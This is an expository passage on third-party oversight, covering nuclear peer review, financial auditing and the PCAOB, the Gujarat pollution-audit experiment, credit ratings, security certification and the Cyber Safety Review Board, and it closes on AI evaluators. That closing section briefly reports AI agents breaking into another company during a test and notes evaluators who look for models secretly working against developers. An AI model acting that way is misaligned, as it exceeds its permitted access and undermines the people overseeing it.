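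INPO was one of several influences on safety after 1979. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* gives part of the credit to the NRC's reforms. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the protest movements with any safety culture the industry had, because their members learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants. It also notes that the accident brought more rules and stricter enforcement. Owners also had a commercial reason to improve, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

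These causes are difficult to separate because they affected the same plants in the same years. INPO required every utility to seek accreditation, so no group of American plants faced the new federal rules without it. The Peach Bottom case suggests that the two systems helped each other, with INPO examining management closely and the NRC supplying the threat. But federal oversight had gaps too. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, by the watchdog group POGO, counted 389 high-priority safety improvements that plant operators claimed to have made but the NRC had not verified.

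### The cost of secrecy

People who live near a reactor cannot look up its INPO grade. The usual defence of this secrecy is that people speak more openly in confidence, which is the reason officials once gave for withholding air-crash findings. Executives may also accept harsher criticism in private. The government still had some information, because NRC inspectors stationed at the plants could read INPO's evaluation and accreditation reports.

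The public could not easily judge whether INPO or the NRC was acting on what it knew. At Peach Bottom, the company received serious warnings for two years before the shutdown, but because the warnings were private, outsiders could not use them to demand faster action. Public Citizen had to file a freedom-of-information request in 1987 to seek the correspondence between the NRC and INPO on training.

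Secrecy also exposes a weakness in Rees's argument. If bad news about one plant hurts every utility, the utilities have a shared reason to hide embarrassing problems as well as to prevent accidents. Fixing a dangerous plant serves both aims, but it may be expensive, and the public might never learn of the problem. Other industries, including AI, could have the same mixed incentives if bad news about one company hurts the rest.

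### After Chernobyl

The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union showed that an accident could damage the nuclear industry in countries with different reactors and a different political system. On 15 May 1989, about 140 delegates from 29 countries met in Moscow to launch the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The hosts were Walter Marshall, who ran Britain's largest electricity company, and Nikolai Lukonin, the Soviet minister of atomic energy.

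WANO extended peer review and the sharing of operating experience to plants abroad. It first reviewed a plant in 1992, at Paks in Hungary, but did not require members to undergo reviews until 2006. By 2010 every commercial nuclear plant in the world had received at least one review.

Those plants included Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where three reactors melted down in March 2011 after a tsunami flooded the site. WANO expanded its work in response. Reviewers who compare a plant with good practice elsewhere can spot careless maintenance or weak training, but they are less likely to notice a danger that the whole industry has underestimated.

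## Accounting scandals and the oversight of auditors

American accountants organized as a profession well before federal law required companies to hire them. They formed a national association in 1887, and in 1896 New York became the first state to reserve the title of certified public accountant (CPA) for people who passed its examination. Accountants without the title could still audit a company's books, so the law was closer to certification than to full licensing.

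US law began to guarantee auditors a market after the stock market crash of 1929. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that sold new shares or bonds to the public had to publish accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which extended the requirement to the yearly accounts of companies listed on stock exchanges. Many large companies were already paying for audits before these laws. At a Senate hearing in 1933, Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the auditors, and Arthur Carter, speaking for New York's accountants, replied, "Our conscience."

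This history fits Wilensky's sequence better than that of the steamboat engineers, because the occupation already had enough members to do the work when the crash created demand for it.

Each company continued to choose and pay its own auditor, an arrangement called the auditee-pays model. An auditor who refuses to approve a company's accounts may lose the client. Outside investors and lenders, who lose money if the accounts are false, have little or no say in choosing the auditor.

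### McKesson and Robbins

Accounting Today's *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked* argues that accountants had their methods ready when Congress acted. In December 1938, a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins exposed a large gap in those methods. The company's auditors, Price Waterhouse, had not noticed that $18 million of its stock did not exist. Time's *Accounting* noted that the country's roughly 17,000 CPAs had passed rigorous examinations, but that the law otherwise left their work "virtually unregulated".

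McKesson's president, a convicted swindler living under a false name, had invented a trade in crude drugs with his brothers' help. Five Canadian suppliers supposedly held the drugs until McKesson sold them. The auditors testified that these suppliers had confirmed how much they held in letters posted directly to the auditors' offices. Another firm, which supposedly handled the payments, sent monthly statements that were apparently forged. The documents were consistent because the same people had invented the whole trade. Nobody from Price Waterhouse had gone to look at the drugs, and the profession's standards did not require it.

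The SEC ordered hearings on 29 December 1938 and published its 501-page report in 1940 (SEC, 1940). The accountants moved faster, partly because they feared losing the work. One wrote to their professional body, the American Institute of Accountants, that independent auditing would be finished if the SEC started examining listed companies itself. The institute's council adopted new procedures in May 1939, and the annual meeting approved a modified version in September, according to *Extensions of Auditing Procedure* (1939).

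Under the new procedures, auditors had to watch the company count its stock and had to write to its customers to confirm what they owed, where practicable and reasonable. Auditors who skipped either step had to be able to justify their audit opinion without it.

A visit to the warehouses would probably have exposed the McKesson fraud. More letters to suppliers might not have, because the suppliers were invented and had already "confirmed" the stock. The case showed that auditors needed some evidence the client could not fabricate.

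Other occupations also saw a chance to take work from accountants. Time reported that the directors of Schenley Distillers decided accountants could not be expected to know much about whiskey, and hired consulting engineers to confirm that the company's $44 million of inventory existed. This was a small example of the competition for jurisdiction that Abbott described. Accountants kept the work by changing their auditing methods.

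The SEC left auditing methods mostly to the profession for the next six decades, but it could punish individuals. A collection of accounting releases from the SEC (1968) lists a proceeding on whether to suspend or permanently bar the accountant Kenneth Logan from practising before the agency.

### Enron and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

Enron, a Houston energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. It corrected several years of reported profits in November 2001 and went bankrupt in December. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services, so Andersen could have lost both fees if it had disputed the accounts.

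Andersen's staff had also destroyed Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Clients were already leaving, and the firm had collapsed by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Shortly after the conviction, another Andersen client, the telecommunications company WorldCom, admitted that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month.

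Until then, the large accounting firms had reviewed each other's quality controls. Deloitte completed a favourable review of Andersen within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. For auditors of public companies, the act replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation supervised by the SEC.

An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it audits a company listed in the United States. The board can refuse or revoke registration, so registration works like a licence for firms, while the states continue to license individual CPAs. The board also writes auditing standards, subject to the SEC's approval. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and other firms at least every three years. It can fine or bar firms and individuals for misconduct.

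Listed companies and broker-dealers fund the board through a compulsory fee, and the SEC approves the board's budget. The accounting firms therefore cannot weaken the board by withholding money, but the SEC can.

The act also stopped auditors from selling some other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. It required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor, and the partner in charge of an audit to change after five years. But the company still pays the auditor and can keep the same firm indefinitely. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of making companies change firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

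### Did the inspections improve audits?

PCAOB inspectors choose some of an accounting firm's audits, often the riskier ones, read the working papers and question the staff. They check whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinions, but do not audit the companies again.

Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared auditors of US-listed foreign companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with auditors in countries that refused them. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. Countries that admitted inspectors may have differed in other ways, but this is fairly good evidence that the prospect of inspection makes auditors stricter.

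In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after the inspection regime began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. That trust could have been misplaced, and neither study could count the frauds that auditors missed.

The PCAOB's own figures are harder to interpret. Early inspection results for 2024 and 2025 showed fewer audits with insufficient evidence. In the *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, one board member argued that if rising deficiency rates had justified a larger budget, falling rates should justify a smaller one. But inspections might have caused the fall, in which case cutting them could reverse it. The rate also depends on which audits the inspectors choose.

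The SEC has since changed the board's leadership and cut its budget. SEC chairman Paul Atkins pushed out PCAOB chair Erica Williams in July 2025 (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). In January 2026 the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis as her permanent successor, along with three other new members. Logothetis had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the largest firms the board inspects. He knows how audits work, but he now leads the regulator of an industry in which he held a senior position.

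The PCAOB's 2026 budget is about $362 million, 9% less than the year before. It cuts $6 million from inspections, $4 million from enforcement and 52% from the chair's salary, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *‘A New Day at the PCAOB’*. Logothetis, the chair, wants inspectors to use the firms' own internal assessments to identify risky audits. He said this could let them inspect more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Whether this improves inspections will depend on how candid those assessments are.

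A new standard on how accounting firms control the quality of their work is due to take effect on 15 December 2026. Firms say parts of it are too burdensome. Logothetis plans to change it but keep that date, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*. In June he warned that the board could become obsolete unless it evolved over the next three to five years.

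### The Gujarat experiment

Under the American reforms, companies still pay their own auditors, so the reforms don't show what happens when that changes. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors of industrial plants got their work and pay.

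In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered yearly audits of heavily polluting plants after farmers sued the state over waste in an irrigation canal. Plants hired private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the regulator. On paper, the safeguards were strong. Each four-person team needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

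Nobody trusted the audit results. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

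- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings.

To set the bonus, the researchers calculated a gap for each pollutant:

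*gap = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ normal spread of the repeat readings*

The "normal spread" is the standard deviation, which measures how much readings vary between plants. If an auditor reported 140, the repeat visit found 240 and the standard deviation was 100, the gap would be −1. The researchers averaged the gaps for water and for air separately, then averaged the two results. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

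Near the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They could then compare both systems with independent measurements.

| Result near the end of the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat soot and dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
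| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average gap between auditors' and repeat readings, in standard deviations | −0.30 | about −0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for soot and dust, while the repeat readings showed that 59% were above it. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, so auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, which might explain part of the difference but not the cluster of readings just below the limit.

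The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the remaining cluster just below the limit shows that some continued.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, describes a 28% cut in air and water pollutants and does not mention the difference between the two.

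The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70% of cases when it found a reading more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

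The paper estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

### Which change made auditors more honest?

Every plant under the new system received all four changes, so the experiment cannot show how much of the fall in false reports or pollution came from each one. There were too few plants to test the changes separately, but the experiment did provide some evidence about three of them.

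The evidence is strongest for the accuracy bonus. At plants under the new system, reported pollution fell during the first year as the plants cleaned up. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, while reports under the old system stayed flat. This suggests that auditors had still been underreporting pollution and became more honest once they were paid for accuracy. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, and the number of audit firms working under the new system rose from 18 to 27 at the same time, so the new firms could account for some of the jump.

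The evidence for repeat readings is more tentative. When the researchers began checking readings at plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had one checked became more accurate, apparently because they realised their other work might be checked too.

Higher fees probably did little by themselves. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more violations under the new one. If extra income alone made a firm more honest, its reports should have improved under both. The comparison also rules out the explanation that the new system attracted better firms. Higher fees may still have helped alongside the checks, because auditors had more to lose if caught.

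There is no separate estimate of the effect of random assignment or of payment from a pool. The argument for them is about incentives. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would get more work, even if a central pool paid the fees. If the regulator assigned auditors but let fees fall below the cost of measurement, auditors would still be tempted to invent readings. Without repeat readings, a plant could bribe whichever auditor it was assigned.

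Gujarat adopted only part of the package, and the experiment does not show that this reduced version works. The regulator's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking in 2012, and the first two took effect in January 2015 after the court agreed. Software now picks the auditor, so officials cannot steer the choice. But as of 2019 nobody was repeating measurements on site, and officials read the auditors' reports instead, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), an account by one of the study's funders. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or pressure from existing auditors, may explain the omission.

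In August 2025, India adopted national rules that provide for auditors to be assigned at random and bar them from projects in which they have a personal or financial interest, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the rules also need pooled fees and repeat audits.

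The results from Gujarat may not transfer easily to other kinds of audit. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but a financial auditor may need months to understand a large company's books. Duflo and her co-authors suggest longer assignments in such cases. They also warn that the effect could fade after two years, for example if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

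### Rating agencies and the case for reputation

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. From 1975 the SEC officially recognised certain agencies, and financial regulators used their grades in rules on which investments banks and funds could hold. A high grade therefore helped a bank sell an investment even to buyers who doubted the agency's judgement. The bank that created the investment usually chose the agency and paid for the grade.

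Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks combined thousands of home loans into packages and asked rating agencies to rate them. Many received AAA, the safest grade, and later lost much of their value. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a bank that disliked one agency's view could go to a more compliant competitor.

Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues support the idea that payment influenced the ratings. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the team handling new business. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Bad forecasts of house prices probably contributed to the failure too, and changing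 who paid would not have corrected them.

The main defence of the auditee-pays model is that an examiner's reputation is its most valuable asset. Investors have no use for an auditor who approves everything, so a firm that gets caught should lose its other clients as well. On this view, a firm will be strict when:

*chance of being caught × value of the business it would lose > what it gains by being lenient*

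Some evidence suggests that reputation disciplines auditors. Andersen's clients left, and even in Gujarat's old system, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could sometimes charge more. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better where a few large firms share the market.

Andersen is also the best evidence against relying on an audit firm's fear of losing its business to keep it strict. The firm's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion a year, compared with $52 million from Enron. Even a 1% chance of losing that revenue would have cost it $90 million on average, more than a year of Enron's fees. The firm had good reason to be strict, but the partners who handled Enron had built much of their business around that client. They may also have persuaded themselves that the accounts were acceptable. Bazerman and his co-authors, whose work Duflo and colleagues cite, argue that auditors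 cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

The threat was even weaker for the rating agencies. Scholl argues that any penalty was likely to come about a decade later and would never be large enough to put an agency out of business. An agency that refused to rate the packages would have lost customers immediately. He adds that governments have avoided destroying another large accounting firm because so few remain, which weakens the threat for auditors too.

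| Arrangement | Who chose the examiner | Who paid | Who checked the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company audits before 2002 | The company | The company | Other accounting firms, and the SEC in some cases |
| US company audits since Sarbanes-Oxley | Independent directors of the company | The company | The PCAOB |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | The issuer | The issuer | The SEC, with limited powers from 2007 |
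| Gujarat's original audits | The plant | The plant | The regulator, mostly on paper |
| The Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of readings |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Software, at random | The plant, at a fixed fee | The regulator, on paper as of 2019 |

Official recognition made the rating agencies' problem worse, because it guaranteed demand for ratings without ensuring that they were accurate. The securities acts had also guaranteed demand for audits, and Congress added regular outside inspection of auditors only after Enron. A law that requires audits from approved firms can therefore make a lenient auditor more valuable to clients, who need the signature whether or not anyone trusts the audit.

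Scholl, writing about proposals for approved private bodies to certify AI systems, objects that random assignment would also remove the incentive to compete by developing better tests. This is a real drawback that proposals for a state to assign AI auditors would have to address. The Gujarat bonus offers a partial answer, because auditors there could earn more by being accurate even though they could not compete for clients. The bonus worked only because someone else could take the same measurements and check whether the auditors were right.

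Replacing private auditors with government inspectors would avoid the conflict over fees, but Duflo and her co-authors point out in *Making environmental audits honest* that regulators often lack the resources to keep up with a growing industry. Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants. Private auditors can add capacity, provided that the regulator keeps enough staff and money to check a sample of their work.

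## Computer security: certificates, paid assessors and a short-lived review board

Computer security is the closest of these older fields to AI, because both change quickly and attract attackers. A computer system can become unsafe overnight, even if nobody has changed it, because an attacker has found a new way in. Factory smoke changes slowly enough for repeat readings like those in Gujarat. Attackers also study the defences and adapt to them, a problem boiler inspectors never faced.

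### The Morris worm and the first response team

On 2 November 1988, a program written by a Cornell graduate student, Robert Morris, began copying itself across the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly for research. The "worm" got in through two flaws in common software and by guessing passwords. It destroyed no files, but it made so many copies of itself that infected computers could do little else. The widely reported figure of 6,000 infected machines was a rough guess, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The figure apparently came from applying MIT's estimated infection rate of 10% to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked other users put the total at 1,000 to 3,000.

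University experts removed the worm from most sites within two days, but they struggled to coordinate. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach nearby MIT. Many sites disconnected to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the fixes. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) reports that staff at Los Alamos, a government laboratory with no expert on the affected operating system, received conflicting fixes and could not tell which to trust. A fix from a stranger might itself have contained malicious code.

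More than 75 researchers and administrators attended that meeting on 8 November. They recommended a coordination centre, a response team, and training standards for the people who ran computers, many of whom had not understood that they were under attack. On 14 November the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Communications of the ACM. CERT began with five staff and more than 100 specialists on call, and it had no authority over anyone.

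DARPA could act within two weeks because it needed no new law and the experts already worked at universities and laboratories. GAO wanted a stronger body, an interagency group that would set security policy for the whole internet. Instead, other organisations formed their own response teams, and in 1990 a global forum began to connect them, later growing to more than 300 teams. William Scherlis, one of the two DARPA scientists who had proposed the first team, told Communications of the ACM that nobody would have trusted a single team enough.

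A second set of break-ins that November and December showed how hard it is to keep a system secure. The University of California, Berkeley, had sent out a fix for a flaw in a file-transfer program in October. Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw to attackers, so defenders have to install the fix before someone exploits the flaw. Mitre, a research organisation, had fixed many of its computers but missed the one the intruders entered.

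### What a certificate tests

Some computer security workers had wanted a common credential since the mid-1980s, so their campaign, like that of the engineers in Texas, was already under way when disaster struck, in this case the worm. In 1989 several of their organisations formed the body now called ISC2. It agreed on a common body of knowledge in 1992 and launched the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) certificate in 1994, according to ISC2 (2024).

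CISSP candidates need several years of relevant work experience and must pass an exam on subjects ranging from encryption to risk management. ANSI's *ISC2 Certified Information Systems Security Professional* describes the CISSP as a mid-level certificate in technical and managerial knowledge. Holders must renew it, and ISC2 can withdraw it for misconduct.

An accreditor reviews ISC2 itself every five years, as ISC2's *Why CISSP Is the Gold Standard* (2024) explains. The accreditor checks ISC2 against an international standard for bodies that certify people. The review covers how ISC2 tests candidates and does not establish that those who pass are better at stopping attacks.

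One reason for doubt is the kind of question in the examination. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020), a paper on testing students' understanding, describes CISSP and similar examinations as "mostly informational, not conceptual". An informational question might ask what a type of attack is called. A conceptual one might describe an unfamiliar system and ask how an attacker could get around its password check, which is closer to what the job requires.

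In 2010 a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, went further and concluded that the existing certificates created "a dangerously false sense of security", as Dark Reading's *Cybersecurity Expert Shortage Puts U.S. at Risk* reported. ISC2 responded by surveying 700 security professionals. According to Kubota, a journalist who covered the dispute, ISC2 used the results to argue that certification was not the problem. ISC2 and many of the people it surveyed had a stake in that answer.

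Employers evidently value certificates. *What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?* (2025), a study of job advertisements, found that employers asked for one in 50.2% of them, most often CISSP or the management certificate CISM. NIST, the US standards agency, cites surveys in which certified IT staff earned 11.7% more than others and 94% of respondents thought certified colleagues added more value than the certificate cost. In ISC2's *The Value of Cybersecurity Certifications* (2026), many of the 1,533 certificate holders surveyed said their job performance had improved.

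This is weak evidence that certificates make people better at the work. The ISC2 survey included only people who had chosen to get a certificate, and its findings on performance are based on their own opinions. The pay gap could exist because more experienced people are more likely to get certified. A better test would give certified and uncertified people with similar experience the same simulated break-in and compare how many in each group detect it and how quickly.

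### Too early for a licence

In 2013 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, considered whether to go beyond voluntary certificates. Its report, *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?*, concluded that the field was too young, too varied and changing too quickly to treat as one profession. It recommended professionalising a particular security job only if the job's skills and duties were stable, there was evidence that the people doing it fell short, and the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

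The committee worried about two effects of setting a standard too early. By the time experts agree on what to test, some of the material may be out of date, and people who have passed may have little reason to learn anything else. The National Academies' *Approaches to Professionalization*, a chapter of the same report, adds that some of the best security experts taught themselves, so a strict requirement would exclude them during a shortage of security workers. The committee also shared the ACM's doubt about licensing, which was whether anyone could vouch for software as an engineer can for a bridge, and added that security workers also have to contend with attackers.

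Certificates can still help in some jobs. A small company with no security expert has few other ways to judge an applicant, and the Defense Department required CISSP for some of its staff. But two federal organisations told the committee they had opposite policies on certifying experts who testify about digital evidence. One wanted them all certified so that courts would believe them. The other discouraged certification because a good expert might fail the exam and then have to explain the failure under cross-examination.

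In FedTech (2014), people who worked on the CSIS report objected to the committee's conclusion. They had called for certificates in high-level specialties and wanted the federal government to lead by example. The committee also expected parts of the field to be ready eventually, so the two groups disagreed mainly about whether to wait for the knowledge to settle or to use new credentials to help settle it.

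### Assessors whom the merchant hires

The payment card industry examines organisations instead of individuals. The big card companies combined their security rules into one standard in 2004 and two years later founded a council to maintain it. The council approves the firms that assess compliance, which is a form of accreditation. No general federal law requires this, but a shop that wants to take cards must agree to the rules in its contract.

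A large merchant typically hires an approved assessor once a year. The assessor interviews staff, examines a sample of systems and checks them against the standard, which covers matters such as encryption, software updates and access to card data. The merchant sends the report to its bank. If the merchant does not meet the standard, the card companies can penalise the bank, which usually passes the cost on to the merchant. Most small merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire.

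The card companies want strict assessments because fraud costs their banks money and may put people off using cards. But here too the party being assessed pays the assessor, and the merchant would usually prefer to pass quickly and cheaply. Unlike Hartford, which insured the boilers it inspected, the assessor does not insure the merchant, so it has less to lose from a mistake.

Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for many thousands of merchants, passed its assessment in April 2008. In January 2009 it announced that hackers had broken into its network. Prosecutors later said that the hackers had stolen about 130 million card numbers and that the attack had begun in December 2007, before the assessment. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, complained that the assessors had given the company false assurance.

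Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies and maintained that no company had yet been compliant when it was breached. This may have been true, because investigators search much harder after a theft than an assessor does in a routine visit. But the claim was little use to anyone who had relied on a certificate before the breach. If every breached company is judged non-compliant afterwards, no breach can count as evidence against the standard.

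Target, a large American retailer, said it had passed its assessment in September 2013. That November, hackers who had stolen a refrigeration contractor's login details put malicious software on Target's tills and took about 40 million card numbers in under three weeks. Target's security software raised alarms, but staff did not act on them in time. The assessor could not have found software that the hackers had not yet installed. A realistic exercise, unlike a check that the alarm system existed, might have revealed that staff would fail to act on an alarm in time.

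Even a perfect assessment loses value with time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a merchant has no serious security holes on the day of its assessment, that each week brings a 2% chance of a new one, and that nobody closes it before the next assessment. Then:

*chance of still having no serious hole after n weeks = 0.98ⁿ*

The chance is about 59% after 26 weeks and 35% after 52. With an assessment every 13 weeks, it would never fall below about 77%. The card standard partly achieves this by requiring quarterly scans, but the scans can find only flaws that have already been reported.

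A passed assessment means the assessor found that the examined systems met the written requirements at the time. This is useful because many attackers use old, well-known flaws. But a pass does not mean that the company is secure or that it will notice an attack.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Assessors look for weaknesses before an attack, but for decades the United States had no standing public body to investigate major attacks afterwards. In December 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose customers included several federal agencies. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order requiring the Department of Homeland Security to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, which started work in 2022 with members from government and industry.

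The order made the SolarWinds attack the board's first case, but the board never reviewed it. The department instead had the board examine a newer problem, a flaw in Log4j, free software that a huge number of programs use to record events. An attacker who could get a program to record one specially written line could take control of the computer. In July 2022 the board reported that vulnerable copies might remain in use for a decade or longer. Its next report covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers.

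The third report, published in April 2024, was much harder on a single company, Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge credentials that gave them access to senior American officials' email accounts. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. The company had published a probable explanation, later realised it had no evidence for that explanation, and issued a correction only after the board had asked repeatedly.

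People often compared the board to the NTSB, but it had much less power.

| | Cyber Safety Review Board | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | Act of Congress |
| Members | Officials and industry experts, part-time | Five full-time members, confirmed by the Senate |
| Access to evidence | Voluntary cooperation | Subpoenas and control of the wreckage |
| Lawsuits for damages | No equivalent protection for its conclusions | Courts cannot admit its conclusions |
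| Recommendations | Not binding | Not binding |

The board could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies to hand over evidence that might embarrass them. Microsoft cooperated and still received a damning report, but it had good reason to cooperate because it sold a great deal of software to the government. A company with fewer federal customers could have refused, and the board would have had no way to know what evidence it was missing. On the other hand, companies may talk more openly to a body that cannot compel them.

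Critics also objected to the industry members, who might have to judge a competitor or a customer. The board's deputy chair, for example, worked for Google, one of Microsoft's main rivals, and another member acted as deputy chair for the Microsoft review. The argument for including industry members is the same as for the NTSB's party system, but the Cyber Safety Review Board's industry members also helped to write the conclusions.

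On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees, including this board. His memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025). The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reported that the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked group that had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. One industry member, Chris Krebs of the security company SentinelOne, had resigned two days before the dismissals, according to Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon*.

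In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who had served on or worked with two of the department's other committees, called the decision dangerous and purely political. He predicted that the new committees would tell the administration what it wanted to hear. In the administration's defence, the memo applied to every committee, so it did not single out this investigation, and it invited former members to reapply. New governments also often choose their own advisers, though that is a better reason to replace people who give policy advice than to remove investigators in the middle of a case.

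The board existed under an executive order and the department controlled its membership, so one official could dismiss all its members with a memo, whereas abolishing the NTSB would take an act of Congress. Subpoena power would not have prevented the dismissals. Bills introduced in 2026 would establish a successor by statute, and one of them, according to ExecutiveGov, would also give it subpoena power.

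## The people who evaluate and audit AI systems

An AI evaluator tests what an AI system can do and how it behaves. An AI auditor checks a developer's claims, systems and practices against a standard and reports a conclusion. The same organisations often do both jobs, and neither requires a particular degree. According to CNBC (2026), this work was a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry until the summer of 2026, when it emerged that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. By the end of September, the heads of the leading AI companies had promised to let outside evaluators examine their models.

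### Who does the work

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that measures, among other things, how long a task an AI system can complete without help. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and its early work was informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes pilot tests for OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The companies gave the team some non-public access and free computing time. After testing an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, ARC said it could not reliably judge the model's risks without testing the final version and trying to train the model further itself.

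Other evaluators specialise. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model is secretly working against its developer's intentions. Transluce, another nonprofit, studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon.

These are small organisations. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC compares this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR reported for 2024. METR's funding has grown, but these figures make it hard to measure by how much, because donors may pay their commitments over several years. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Six of them now work inside Anthropic, so one assignment takes up more than a tenth of its workforce.

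Businesses have also entered the field. Vals AI, a start-up that tests how well models do the work of particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Anthropic has hired Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Accenture was once part of the same group as Arthur Andersen. Vals and Accenture can presumably add staff faster than a nonprofit that depends on donors, but they need customers, and the companies that build AI models are obvious ones.

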